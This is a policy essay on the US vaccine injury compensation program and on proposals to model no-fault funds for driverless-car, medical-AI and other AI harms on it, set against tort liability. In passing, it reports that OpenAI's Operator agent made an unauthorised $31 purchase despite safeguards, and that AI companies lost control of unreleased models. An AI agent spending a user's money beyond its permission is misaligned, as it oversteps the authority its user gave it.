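# The US vaccine injury compensation program as a model for AI harm funds

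## How the vaccine program works

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 to pay people injured by certain vaccines. Compensation is no-fault, meaning an injured person has to connect the injury to the vaccine but does not have to show that the manufacturer or the nurse did anything wrong. A tax on each dose funds the program. The same Act limits lawsuits against manufacturers, a protection lawyers call a liability shield. Some legal scholars now want to copy this design for self-driving cars, medical AI or AI systems generally. Others would build a different sort of fund or keep AI companies under ordinary tort liability, which lets people sue for harm wrongfully caused to them.

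### The bargain of 1986

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, parents began suing over DTP, the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine, which they blamed for seizures and brain damage in their children. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), from the US health policy organization KFF, traces the wave of vaccine lawsuits partly to sensationalized television programs. As legal costs climbed, some manufacturers left the market and the rest raised their prices. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the arm of the health department that now runs the program, gives the same history in *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, which says the lawsuits threatened to cause shortages and lower vaccination rates.

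Parents, too, were unhappy with lawsuits, which were a slow and uncertain way to pay for a disabled child's care. Congress wanted the new process to be "as swift and uncomplicated as possible", according to a 1989 House report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026).

The program was a trade among parents, manufacturers and the government. Parents agreed to go through the program before suing anyone and to accept caps on some parts of the compensation. In return, they got an easier case to prove, lawyers paid by the program, and the option of going to court if they disliked the result. Manufacturers accepted a tax in exchange for protection from most lawsuits. The government took over answering claims and hoped to get a steady supply of vaccines at stable prices. Claims about the DTP vaccine dominated the early years. KFF attributes the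 surge in petitions, with 1,492 in fiscal 1990 and 2,718 in fiscal 1991, to parents' fears about it.

### The tax and the trust fund

Congress added the program's excise tax, which is charged on sales of covered vaccines, in December 1987. The program covers vaccinations from October 1, 1988 onward. It also paid for some injuries from earlier vaccinations, using general appropriations that began at $80 million a year. Under *26 USC 4131*, whoever makes or imports a covered vaccine owes 75 cents per dose for each disease it protects against, so the tax on a measles, mumps and rubella dose is $2.25.

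Until August 1997, the tax varied by vaccine. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*, it was $4.56 on a dose of DTP and 6 cents on a dose of the version without the pertussis component. That gap suggests Congress had tried to set each vaccine's tax by the claims it expected. The flat 75-cent tax doesn't account for expected claims, so it is the same for a vaccine that injures people relatively often as for one that almost never does.

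The Treasury collects the tax, puts it in the Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund and invests the balance. KFF reports that the fund held $4.66 billion on September 30, 2025. Over the preceding year, the fund earned more from interest ($169 million) than from the tax ($131 million). It spent $314 million that year, mostly on compensation.

A vaccine joins the program only after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress taxes it, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services lists it. The program started with six vaccines and now covers 16 types, including the seasonal flu shot. COVID-19 vaccines are not covered, and HRSA's *Covered vaccines* directs those claims to a separate scheme for public health emergencies.

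### Filing a petition

An injured person of any age can file a petition, as can the parent or guardian of an injured child or the representative of someone who died. The injury's effects must have lasted more than six months, or required both a hospital stay and surgery, or ended in death. According to HRSA's *Who Can File a Petition*, an injury petition must be filed within three years of the first symptom, and a death petition within two years of the death and four years of the first symptom. When the department adds a vaccine or injury to its list, people hurt up to eight years before the change have two years after it to file.

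The petition goes to the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government. It names the Secretary of Health and Human Services as the opposing party. The manufacturer isn't a party, so it doesn't have to defend the claim.

A special master, a judicial officer who sits without a jury, decides the case. The *Public Health Service Act*, which contains the program's rules, caps the number of special masters at eight, and the court's judges appoint them for four-year terms. The Act also requires the court to write rules for a "less-adversarial, expeditious, and informal proceeding", with flexible standards of evidence and no exchange of documents or testimony between the sides beyond what the special master orders. The special masters are together informally called the Vaccine Court.

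HRSA's medical staff review the petitioner's records. The Justice Department then files the government's position in a Rule 4 report. If the government does not dispute causation, the special master goes straight to deciding the amount of compensation. Otherwise, the special master first decides whether the petitioner should receive any. Some petitioners settle with the government without any finding that the vaccine injured them.

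### Two ways to prove the same kind of case

The difficulty of a case depends mostly on the injury table, the official list of vaccines, injuries and time windows. The current table has 14 injuries. Some are listed for only one vaccine type, such as chronic arthritis for rubella vaccines, while others, such as shoulder injury and fainting, are listed for 15 of the 16 types. If the injury fits the table's definition and the first symptom came within the window, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused the injury.

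The government can rebut the presumption by showing that something else more likely than not caused the injury. Congress specified that an "idiopathic, unexplained, unknown" cause does not count, so a petitioner with a table injury wins if the cause remains unknown.

Suppose a 45-year-old warehouse worker gets a flu shot on October 1, 2026, and cannot lift her arm the next morning. She has no surgery, so she cannot file until her symptoms have lasted more than six months, which takes her into April 2027. Her deadline is early October 2029. She files on June 1, 2027, with her vaccination record and her medical records from before and after the shot. Shoulder injury is listed in the table for flu vaccines, so if her symptoms fit the definition and the time window, she needs no expert to explain how an injection can damage a shoulder. The government's doctors agree, the Justice Department concedes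 causation, and only the amount of compensation is left to settle.

Now change the injury. The same worker gets the same shot, her arm is fine, and three weeks later she loses the sight in one eye. The table has no entry for that, so hers is an off-table claim, and she must prove that the vaccine caused the loss. (She would face the same burden with a shoulder injury whose first symptom came outside the window.)

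The test for such claims comes from *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005), a decision by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases. Margaret Althen received tetanus and hepatitis A vaccinations in March 1997 and later lost vision. A special master rejected her claim, the Court of Federal Claims reversed that decision, and the government appealed. The Federal Circuit held that Althen had met her burden of proof.

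The Federal Circuit's *Oliver v. Sec'y of Health & Human Servs* (2018) sets out what a petitioner must show, each part by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not):

1. a medical theory connecting the vaccination to the injury;
2. a logical account of how, in this person's own case, the shot led to the harm;
3. a proximate temporal relationship between the two.

The vaccine must also have been a substantial factor in the injury, which is more than being one link in the chain.

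The warehouse worker would probably need to hire an expert for the first part, who might testify that an immune response to a vaccine can damage the optic nerve. She would need evidence about her own case for the second: healthy eyes before the shot, inflammation on the scan afterward, tests that found no infection, and perhaps a note from her doctor suspecting the vaccine. The expert would have to explain for the third part why such a reaction should take about three weeks. The government will likely bring its own expert to dispute all three parts.

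The worker must prove every part of the *Althen* test. In *White v. HHS* (December 2025), the Federal Circuit upheld a special master's findings against the petitioner on the theory and the timing, so it did not need to reach the second part. Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service still consider the *Althen* test a much lighter burden than a tort suit, in which the worker would have to prove both medical causation and the manufacturer's fault.

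### What the program pays

An award covers past and future medical and care costs that nobody else will reimburse. Congress defined these costs broadly to include rehabilitation, special education, equipment, counseling and travel. If someone needs residential care, the amount awarded for it must be enough to let them keep living at home. The program generally pays after insurers and state programs do.

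The program also compensates for lost earnings. For an adult like the warehouse worker, the special master projects what she would have earned. A child has no earnings record, so the Act bases lost earnings from age 18 onward on the average pay of private, non-farm workers, less taxes and the cost of health insurance.

The program pays at most $250,000 for pain, suffering and emotional distress. If the person died, the estate receives a death benefit of $250,000. Congress has not indexed either amount to inflation since the program began. The program does not pay punitive damages. The fund pays awards as a lump sum, but the special master may order that some or all of the money go into an annuity.

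A successful petitioner's award also includes reasonable lawyers' fees and costs. A petitioner who loses can still get them if the claim was made in good faith and had a reasonable basis. The lawyer may not charge the client anything more. In an American personal injury suit, the lawyer typically takes a share of the winnings and gets nothing for a loss, so the program's fee rules should make it easier to find a lawyer for a doubtful or modest claim.

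### Appealing, refusing and suing

Either side has 30 days to ask a judge of the Court of Federal Claims to review a special master's decision. The judge can set aside findings that are arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law, or can send the case back. The losing side then has 60 days to appeal to the Federal Circuit.

Once judgment is final, the petitioner has 90 days to choose whether to accept the result or refuse it and file a lawsuit. She can refuse even if she won an award. If she files nothing, the law treats her as having accepted.

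Under the U.S. Code's *Petitions for compensation*, anyone seeking more than $1,000 from a manufacturer over a covered vaccine must first file a timely petition with the program. They may sue only after rejecting the program's judgment, or after withdrawing the petition because the program missed its deadline. Even then, the manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn the patient directly, or for side effects that were unavoidable in a properly prepared vaccine with proper directions and warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court read the clause on unavoidable side effects as ruling out claims of defective design.

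A petitioner who does sue starts over, and the jury does not hear what the special master concluded. State time limits for suing stop running while the petition is pending. The trial has separate stages for liability, ordinary damages and punitive damages.

Petitioners can also leave the program if a special master does not decide their petition within 240 days. Congress originally set the period at 365 days, then shortened it in 1989 and added the right to withdraw. For the warehouse worker who filed on June 1, 2027, day 240 is January 27, 2028, or later if either side has obtained a pause. If she has no decision by then, the special master must notify her, and she has 30 days to choose whether to withdraw or stay.

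For a long time, few petitioners went on to sue vaccine manufacturers. Federal auditors wrote in 2014 that petitioners "rarely exercise this option". More do now, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the main reason appears to be Gardasil, Merck's vaccine against human papillomavirus. Hundreds of people who had filed petitions sued Merck in 2022, most of them after completing or leaving the program. In 2025 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled against three plaintiffs who had filed their petitions too late and wanted to sue anyway, holding that a late petition does not allow a person to sue.

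Special masters can sometimes deny fees to lawyers who file petitions only as a step toward suing the manufacturer. In *Stratton*, a Gardasil case, a lawyer requested more than $10,000 in fees after withdrawing the petition at the deadline. The chief special master refused, noting that the petition was clearly a formality before suing Merck and that the same lawyer had filed and withdrawn about 320 others. He did not set a general rule, so fee requests in withdrawn Gardasil petitions are still decided case by case.

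## The case for copying the program for self-driving cars and AI

The 1999 review *No-fault vaccine insurance* suggested that the vaccine program's apparent success might encourage no-fault plans for other products, "both medical and nonmedical". Since 2017, legal writers have proposed such plans for medical AI, driverless cars and experimental AI systems.

The argument for copying the program starts with a product that does a great deal of good but still hurts some people. *Navigating the future*, a Brookings Institution proposal by Totaro and Raso (2025), reports that about 40,000 people die on US roads each year and that human error contributes to roughly 94% of serious crashes. If driverless cars halved the deaths but caused a much smaller number of their own, the country would be far better off. Yet manufacturers could be sued over every person their cars killed and would collect nothing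 for the people their cars saved. Totaro and Raso worry that companies, especially small ones, will hold the technology back because neither they nor their insurers can estimate the liability.

Fault is also hard to establish when nobody is driving. Law professor Tracy Pearl, in *Compensation at the Crossroads* (2019), borrows an example in which a Mercedes hits a barrier because a Google product gave it the wrong location. A court could blame Mercedes, Google, or the person in the car, who didn't correct the error. Pearl expects courts to settle such questions eventually, but probably not for decades. Until then, neither victims nor manufacturers can predict a verdict.

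In *Artificial Intelligence and Medical Liability (Part II)*, a 2017 post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Shailin Thomas argues that the usual rules fail patients too. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from its product however careful it was. A Stanford algorithm diagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer, at least as well as expert dermatologists but was right less than 75% of the time, so Thomas reasons that strict liability could expose its developer to a claim one time in four. That estimate is surely too high, since many wrong readings do no lasting harm. The gentler rule for drugs mostly makes companies liable for inadequate testing or warnings. Under that rule, a developer that tests constantly and discloses its error rate would usually win, and the patient would get nothing.

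Injured people need money for treatment and lost wages while they wait for a decision. Pearl points to the fund for victims of a 2007 bridge collapse in Minnesota, which guaranteed decisions within 120 days. But that fund dealt with a single disaster, so it is weak evidence about a permanent program that judges new claims every year.

Supporters also cite the history of vaccines. In *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), which proposes a fund for experimental AI, Ha-Chi Tran recounts that by 1984 only one US company still made the DTP vaccine. AI has had no comparable exodus of companies. Tran concedes that liability rules have not demonstrably held back AI innovation so far, but argues that governments should act before they do.

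### Pearl's crash fund

Pearl wants a fund to give courts "breathing room" while they work out the law. She settled on the vaccine program after ruling out the other kinds of victim fund. BP financed the fund for victims of its 2010 oil spill and paid the person who ran it. Pearl thinks the public would rightly distrust car companies that did the same, because they might hide defects. Charitable funds, such as the one that distributed donations after the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, are too limited. Taxpayers financed the September 11 fund, but Congress created it when the airlines feared collapse, and she sees no such emergency in the car market. That leaves a fund financed by a tax on the product, and the vaccine program is the best-known example.

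She adds that the vaccine program has a better and longer track record than many other funds. Her evidence includes the more than 12,000 claims people had filed, which show that they used the program but not how well it served them.

Her fund would cover only cars at Levels 4 and 5 of the industry's automation scale, which do not rely on a human to take over. She thinks an inattentive driver is more likely to be the cause when a less automated car crashes.

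Suppose one of these cars hits a cyclist and breaks his leg. He sends a short petition and his medical records to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, which would run the fund. A lawyer is optional, and he doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. NHTSA then calculates an offer. If he accepts it, he gives up the right to sue the companies that designed, built or programmed the car. If he thinks it is too low, he can refuse it and sue them, but he cannot sue them without going through the fund first. Either way, he can still sue anyone else who contributed to the crash, such as a construction company that blocked the bike lane. The fund pays only for injuries and deaths, so he has to turn to an insurer for his ruined bicycle.

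Buyers and sellers would share a tax on each car. Pearl estimates it at under $1,000, less than 2% of the price, and stresses that her figures are very rough. She takes 35,000 fatal crashes a year at $1.4 million each and 2.4 million injuries at about $7,000 each, and assumes that driverless cars would prevent 94% of them. That should leave 6%, but she counts only 1,050 fatal crashes and 72,000 injury crashes, which is 3%, so she has mistakenly halved the total. With the right percentage, the fund would pay out nearly $4 billion a year instead of $2 billion, and the tax on her projected 7.4 million sales would be about $530 per car instead of $270. Her $7,000 average is also for mild and moderate injuries, and leaves out the 3% that are worse. Still, even twice the corrected tax would be small next to the price of a new car.

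Companies could choose whether to join. One that stayed out would get no protection, and people injured by its cars could only sue. One that joined would have to share safety data with NHTSA and fix the problems the agency found. NHTSA might require it to disclose security flaws, install a particular patch in every car or change a design by a deadline. Pearl proposes these duties to answer the objection that a fund weakens the incentive to build safe cars. They would also give NHTSA information it has struggled to get, because its 2016 guidance made sharing data voluntary. NHTSA would enforce the duties mainly by threatening to remove companies from the fund, which would work only if companies valued the protection.

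Pearl proposes no limits on lawsuits against car companies, whereas someone who leaves the vaccine program to sue still faces the 1986 Act's limits, including the bar on claims of defective design. The car companies' protection would depend on victims preferring the fund's money to a trial, and research she cites suggests that more victims choose a fund when it pays close to what they could win in court. Pearl would let the fund's administrators set payments for pain and suffering. If they copied the vaccine program's $250,000 cap, the most badly hurt people would have the most reason to sue, and manufacturers fear those cases most.

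Pearl also departs from the vaccine program by letting manufacturers opt out, which the vaccine tax does not allow. She would have NHTSA decide claims instead of a court because judges are unlikely to know much about driverless cars. Her proposal has no injury table, which is reasonable for broken bones, but NHTSA would still need a rule for crashes caused by a human in another car. Her fund would also pay the cyclist in full and let his car insurer recover its share from the award, whereas the vaccine program generally pays only what insurers and state programs do not. Paying in full costs the fund more, but it removes the insurer's reason to sue the manufacturer.

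### Funds for crashes, patients and AI trials

The Brookings proposal is less detailed. Totaro and Raso like the idea of NHTSA running the fund but note that courts might be more independent. They would exclude at least those companies that deliberately violate safety standards or commit fraud, and they ask whether the fund should also exclude manufacturers that acted negligently. That would require someone to decide whether a manufacturer was negligent, which a no-fault fund is meant to avoid.

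Tran's fund is for regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a government relaxes some rules so companies can test new products. An injured person often proves negligence by showing that a company broke a safety rule, but in a sandbox the regulator may have suspended that rule. Tran argues that a government that designs and supervises the trial shares responsibility for the harm and should help pay for it. Public money would also let small companies, particularly in poorer countries, join trials they could not otherwise risk. Tran cites vaccine programs as the model, but the fund would not have the US program's tax on the product.

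| Proposal | Who pays | Who may claim | What they must prove | Are lawsuits barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Buyers and sellers, through a tax on each driverless car | People injured in crashes of fully driverless cars, or their estates | Injury in such a crash, without fault; no detailed test of causation | No, but victims must file with the fund first, and those who accept its money give up the right to sue |
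| Totaro and Raso | Manufacturers that join, perhaps according to miles driven, and possibly the federal government | Victims of driverless car accidents | Not settled, including whether the victim's own fault matters | No; the fund replaces a lawsuit only for those who take part |
| Thomas | Whoever pays for medical care, through a small share of the cost of each visit that uses an algorithm | Patients whom a medical algorithm harms | A complication on an official list, with another route for new ones | In effect, since neither doctors nor companies would be liable |
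| Tran | The government | People harmed by AI in a sandbox trial | Harm, and a causal link to the AI system | No; the fund would run alongside strict liability |

Dropping the fault requirement solves only part of the problem of proof. Tran stresses that even developers often cannot explain why a neural network produced a particular output, and that many companies may have contributed to one system. Those facts make carelessness hard to prove, but they can make it just as hard to prove that the system caused the harm, which claimants would still have to do under Tran's proposal. The vaccine program eases this burden with its injury table. Tran leaves the detailed design to each country and offers no equivalent.

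Thomas wants a table that officials would update as algorithms change. Writing it would be harder than Thomas suggests. A vaccine injury is a new condition that appears after the shot, so a table can name the condition and a time window. But when an algorithm misses a melanoma, the patient already has the cancer, and her injury is the treatment she lost. To measure that injury, someone has to judge whether a dermatologist would have caught the tumor and whether catching it would have helped, which a time window can't show. Thomas also describes the vaccine program as one in which patients "simply report their injury" and qualifying patients get paid. That is roughly right for a straightforward table claim, but not for an off-table one.

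### Harm across borders

All these funds assume that one country can handle the claim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers cases in which it can't. For example, a company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an open model from a US developer. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, but the law is unclear on whether the American developer owes anything.

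Tran finds a partial model in the no-fault schemes for COVID-19 vaccines set up by the World Health Organization, UNICEF and Covax, the global vaccine-sharing effort. People could claim through one channel without proving fault, even in war zones and countries with weak courts. Manufacturers could ship vaccines quickly without first working out their liability in every country.

Tran takes from this the idea of a shared pool of money and a single place to claim, but is much warier about asking governments to fund it. Governments backed COVID-19 vaccines to end an emergency, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit. With a public fund, taxpayers could bear the losses while companies keep the gains. Tran therefore finds full government funding easier to defend where the government is deeply involved in the risky activity, as in a sandbox, or benefits directly from it. For other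 cross-border harm, Tran looks to nuclear power, where private insurers pay first, national funds pay next and groups of governments cover some of the rest. Tran does not propose a specific institution.

### How much of the money reaches victims

Supporters of a fund can also cite Dean Ball (2025), who writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the vaccine program delivers an estimated 85% of damages to victims, while only about half of the money in tort litigation reaches them.

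The comparison goes back to *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability*, a Congressional Budget Office study (Beider and Elliott, 2003). It puts transaction costs in the vaccine program at 15%, which leaves Ball's figure of 85%. For tort cases, it estimates that victims received 46 cents of each dollar and the rest went to lawyers and insurance expenses. The White House's *Economic Report of the President* (2004) gives the same 46 cents and splits it into 22 for economic losses and 24 for things like pain and suffering.

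The gap is large enough that an AI fund could fall well short of 85% and still do better than the courts. But the estimate is more than 20 years old, and Beider and Elliott warned that a no-fault program for other injuries would probably not match the vaccine program's costs, partly because it would have to establish who was responsible for each injury. With AI, that could mean deciding how far a model developer, an app maker and a hospital were each responsible. The percentage also doesn't account for people who get nothing, so a fund could turn away most claimants and still report low overheads.

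Ball does not want a fund. He proposes that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers that meet safety standards. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over what other people do with their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This is half of the 1986 bargain, since developers get a liability shield but victims get no new source of money. He leaves self-driving cars out of the plan because he thinks existing law can handle them reasonably well.

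### What would count as a dose?

The vaccine tax works partly because doses are easy to count. A levy on driverless cars might be charged per ride instead. The driverless taxi company Waymo gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Nobody has proposed such a levy, but as an illustration, suppose it were 75 cents a ride, the same as the vaccine tax for one disease. At 500,000 rides a week, it would raise about $19.5 million a year. At Pearl's average costs, that would cover about 14 deaths, or nearly 2,800 mild to moderate injuries.

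A levy on rides suits a company like Waymo, which sells trips to passengers, better than Pearl's one-time tax on car sales. It would also rise with use, like Totaro and Raso's mileage formula. Waymo's growth weakens the claim that driverless cars need a fund to get on the road. But Totaro and Raso worried most about smaller companies, and Waymo has Alphabet's financial backing.

A general-purpose AI model has no obvious unit to tax, as a vaccine has a dose. One user asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, while another sets an AI agent to work for hours inside a company's accounts. A charge per message would treat these uses alike, and a charge for computing time would reflect electricity use more than risk. This need not rule out a levy, since the flat vaccine tax also ignores differences in risk. Measuring use is a bigger obstacle, because when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download,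 there may be no sale to tax and no record of how often people use it.

A levy on AI companies' revenue would avoid most of the counting. Ball makes a related argument that regulation should target companies because their models change almost weekly. But besides raising money, each vaccine dose gives the program a named person, a product and a date from which the injury table's time windows run. A retiree might wire her savings to a scammer who used an AI-generated copy of her grandson's voice. She never used the model, and she may never find out which one the scammer used. A revenue levy could finance a fund to compensate her, but the fund would still have to decide whether an AI model caused her loss and whether to cover losses like hers.

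The four funds avoid this problem because they are limited to settings where someone already keeps records, such as a car sale, a medical visit or a supervised trial, and none of them would cover the retiree.

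## The case for keeping lawsuits or building a different fund

A successful lawsuit compensates the injured person and makes the company that hurt her pay. The vaccine program also compensates injured people, but every manufacturer of a vaccine pays the same tax on each dose, however many people its product injures. Critics of copying the program for AI worry that companies will be less careful if carelessness costs them nothing extra.

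### The deterrence objection

Suppose two companies each sell 10 million units of a product a year, and a fund pays $100,000 for each injury. The careful company's product injures 20 people and the careless company's injures 130. The fund needs $15 million, which it can raise with a vaccine-style levy of 75 cents a unit. Each company pays $7.5 million, which is $5.5 million more than the payouts for the careful company's injuries and $5.5 million less than the payouts for the careless company's.

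Suppose the careless company could cut its injuries to 20 by spending $6 million a year on testing. That would prevent $11 million of harm. If injured people could sue and collect in full, the company would save that $11 million. Under the levy it would save nothing, because it would still owe 75 cents a unit. Even if the government then cut the levy to match the lower payouts, the company would save only $5.5 million, because its competitor would get the other half.

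*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that AI companies might underinvest in safety research for this reason. Real lawsuits deter less than the example implies, since many injured people never sue and insurance reduces what defendants pay themselves. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, think liability has little effect on ordinary drivers, who mostly just face higher premiums later, but is a major financial incentive for car manufacturers.

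Lawsuits also bring out information. Someone suing a manufacturer can demand its emails and test results, whereas the manufacturer isn't a party to a vaccine petition. In a suit over a 2010 death in Georgia, the family's lawyers discovered that General Motors had changed a faulty ignition switch without changing its part number. GM began recalling the cars in 2014. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. Lawsuits would expose such incidents only if someone who could sue was hurt, and companies often settle on condition that the documents stay secret.

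Supporters of a fund can reply that the levy could be experience-rated, meaning that each company would pay according to its past claims, as insurance customers often do. The careless company above would then pay $13 million and the careful one $2 million, so the testing would be worth paying for. But a new company has no past claims, and claims about an old model are a poor guide to the risks of its replacement. Regulators can also require care directly, and Pearl would make companies share safety data and fix problems as a condition of joining the fund.

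### *Bruesewitz* and who polices vaccine design

The vaccine program leaves safety mostly to regulators. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether Congress had meant regulators to replace lawsuits over a vaccine's design.

Hannah Bruesewitz received a dose of DTP vaccine in April 1992, at six months old. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 over the next month. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, and a special master eventually denied it. They rejected the judgment and sued in 2005, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

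The case depended on the meaning of a clause in the 1986 Act that protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper directions and warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, read the clause as taking the vaccine's design as given. He reasoned that someone can always imagine a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient. If a different design counted as a way to avoid a side effect, no side effect would be unavoidable. He also noted that product liability law recognizes defects in manufacturing, warnings and design, and that the clause mentions only the first two. He thought Congress could hardly have expected to bring manufacturers back into the market by taxing them while leaving them open to design claims.

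Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have required the manufacturer to show in each case that no feasible design could have avoided the harm without compromising the vaccine's cost or usefulness. She pointed out that the majority's reading made 13 words of the clause unnecessary, which Scalia conceded. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), partly supports her by calling the statute ambiguous, and argues that the majority imposed its own policy view because it distrusted state tort law.

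Sotomayor's practical objection matters most for AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine submitted to it is safe and effective. It doesn't consider whether the manufacturer could have designed a better one, and no federal law requires manufacturers to keep improving their designs, which lawsuits had pressured them to do. Scalia answered that the Act directs the health department to promote safer vaccines, requires reports of side effects, and leaves the FDA free to revoke a license. He added that a substitute for lawsuits does not have to work the way lawsuits do.

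After the decision, people can still sue over a badly made batch, for example, and over some failures to warn. A liability shield on the same terms would protect AI developers much more completely than vaccine makers. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so there is rarely an equivalent of a bad batch, and harmful behavior usually comes from how the developer designed and trained the model. Without design claims, most suits against the developer would probably fail.

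### Did the shield save the vaccine supply?

The U.S. Supreme Court describes a vaccine market in serious trouble before the Act. Product liability suits against DTP manufacturers rose from nine in total between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Lederle, the only remaining American manufacturer, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine.

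The vaccine market did not collapse, and the program now covers far more vaccines than it did at the start. The Act probably helped, since it moved most claims away from manufacturers just as lawsuits were driving them out of the market. But the federal government also began buying vaccines for poor and uninsured children in 1994, manufacturers introduced new vaccines at much higher prices, and a pertussis vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the one that had prompted most of the lawsuits. Even with manufacturers protected from most lawsuits, the country ran short of several childhood vaccines in 2001 and 2002.

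The timing also makes it hard to say which part of the Act helped. Courts disagreed about whether the Act barred design claims until *Bruesewitz*. Georgia's supreme court allowed one in 2008, while a federal appeals court ruled against the Bruesewitz family in 2009. So the market had lasted two decades without a settled bar on design claims. Requiring claimants to go through the program first may have protected manufacturers enough.

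Some politicians now want to end vaccine makers' protection from lawsuits. Representative Paul Gosar's End the Vaccine Carveout Act, introduced in July 2025, would let injured people sue manufacturers directly. That same month, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the program broken and promised to fix it. The case for repeal rests partly on deterrence, the argument that a company that profits from a product should answer for its design. Opponents fear a repeat of the 1980s, when lawsuits led some manufacturers to stop making vaccines. The American Academy of Pediatrics sided with the manufacturer, Wyeth, in *Bruesewitz*.

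Opponents of lawsuits have the stronger argument about vaccines with few manufacturers. Even failed lawsuits cost money to defend, and when only one or two companies make a vaccine, there can be a shortage if one stops. Children may then go without a vaccine whose benefits far exceed its risks.

### Do AI developers need the same protection?

Vaccine manufacturers in the 1980s earned little from each dose, so they could easily escape the lawsuits by leaving the market. AI developers expect to earn far more. Haykel cites an April 2025 news report that OpenAI forecast more than $125 billion in revenue for 2029. Developers' profits will be smaller than their revenue because they spend huge sums on computing, but a company expecting sales like that has a strong reason to stay. Abraham and Rabin make the same point about driverless cars. They think the likely profits are too large for liability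 to discourage many companies. A small developer with one product may be in a position closer to that of a vaccine manufacturer such as Lederle.

Governments also recommend vaccines, and states require many of them for school. A child who gets a shot helps protect other children, which gives her family a good claim on public help if it injures her. People don't need to use chatbots to protect others, though they do sometimes encounter AI without choosing it. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares and bought full-price tickets because it wrongly told him he could claim the discount later. A Canadian tribunal ruled in his favor in 2024. His case supports making sure that people like him get paid, but not shielding the company from lawsuits.

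The biggest difference between vaccines and AI may be how they are regulated before they go on sale. Manufacturers need a license for a vaccine, and more than 90 FDA regulations govern how they make it, including the factory's plumbing and ventilation. The main state laws on advanced AI, in California, New York and Illinois, focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government has recently moved closer to licensing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), one Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The White House has also given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

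Stricter review would make a liability shield easier to defend, but reviewers also need reliable tests. OpenAI built safeguards to stop its agent Operator from buying things without permission and cleared it for limited release. In February 2025, Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission. Haykel doubts that the science of AI reliability is mature enough to justify protecting developers from lawsuits.

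### Funds that charge whoever caused the harm

Abraham and Rabin would restrict lawsuits more than the vaccine program does, yet preserve more deterrence. Their model is workers' compensation, under which employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault and workers give up most lawsuits. Once a quarter of registered vehicles were driverless, manufacturers would pay for nearly every bodily injury arising from those cars. Driverless cars are still far below that share.

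At first, each manufacturer would contribute according to its market share. Once the fund had enough data, it would charge each manufacturer according to how often and how badly its cars hurt people. Manufacturers would then have a reason to look for new fixes. For example, if cars begin sending each other warnings, one car might crash because another failed to send its signal. The manufacturer of the car that crashed would still pay for its passengers' injuries, so it would have a reason to design cars that can cope with a missing signal.

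The fund would pay victims' medical costs, minus small copayments, and up to $1 million in lost wages. It would also pay up to $500,000 for pain and suffering from lasting injuries, twice the vaccine program's cap. Victims could not sue over an ordinary defect, even a brake failure, but they could still seek punitive damages for egregious misconduct if state law allowed it. Those suits would preserve some of litigation's power to uncover documents. Abraham and Rabin would make their scheme compulsory, unlike Pearl's. They worry that if manufacturers could choose, one facing many suits over a bad design might join the fund instead of fixing the car.

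*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes a fund to cover gaps in tort law. Courts usually hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems fail in ways that nobody could have foreseen. As in the schemes that protect bank deposits, AI companies in each sector would have to pay into a fund in advance, with riskier companies paying more. The fund would compensate people whose lawsuits would probably fail, while lawsuits would continue where the harm was foreseeable. This would still deter ordinary carelessness, but it would give developers a reason to argue that every failure was unforeseeable, so that the fund pays instead of them.

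### Liability, immunity or a fund?

Haykel compares three broad policies for AI agents: holding developers liable, giving them immunity in return for safety measures, and paying victims from a no-fault fund.

In a lawsuit, the reporter would have to show that OpenAI was at fault, and OpenAI could reply that he had logged Operator into his grocery account himself. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C., a victim who is even 1% at fault can collect nothing. In 33 other states, he would lose if his share of the blame reached 50% or 51%, depending on the state. Haykel suggests that legislatures presume the developer liable when its agent departs from published safety practices, unless the developer can show that it took reasonable precautions. A $31 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, but the same failure could have led to a much larger loss.

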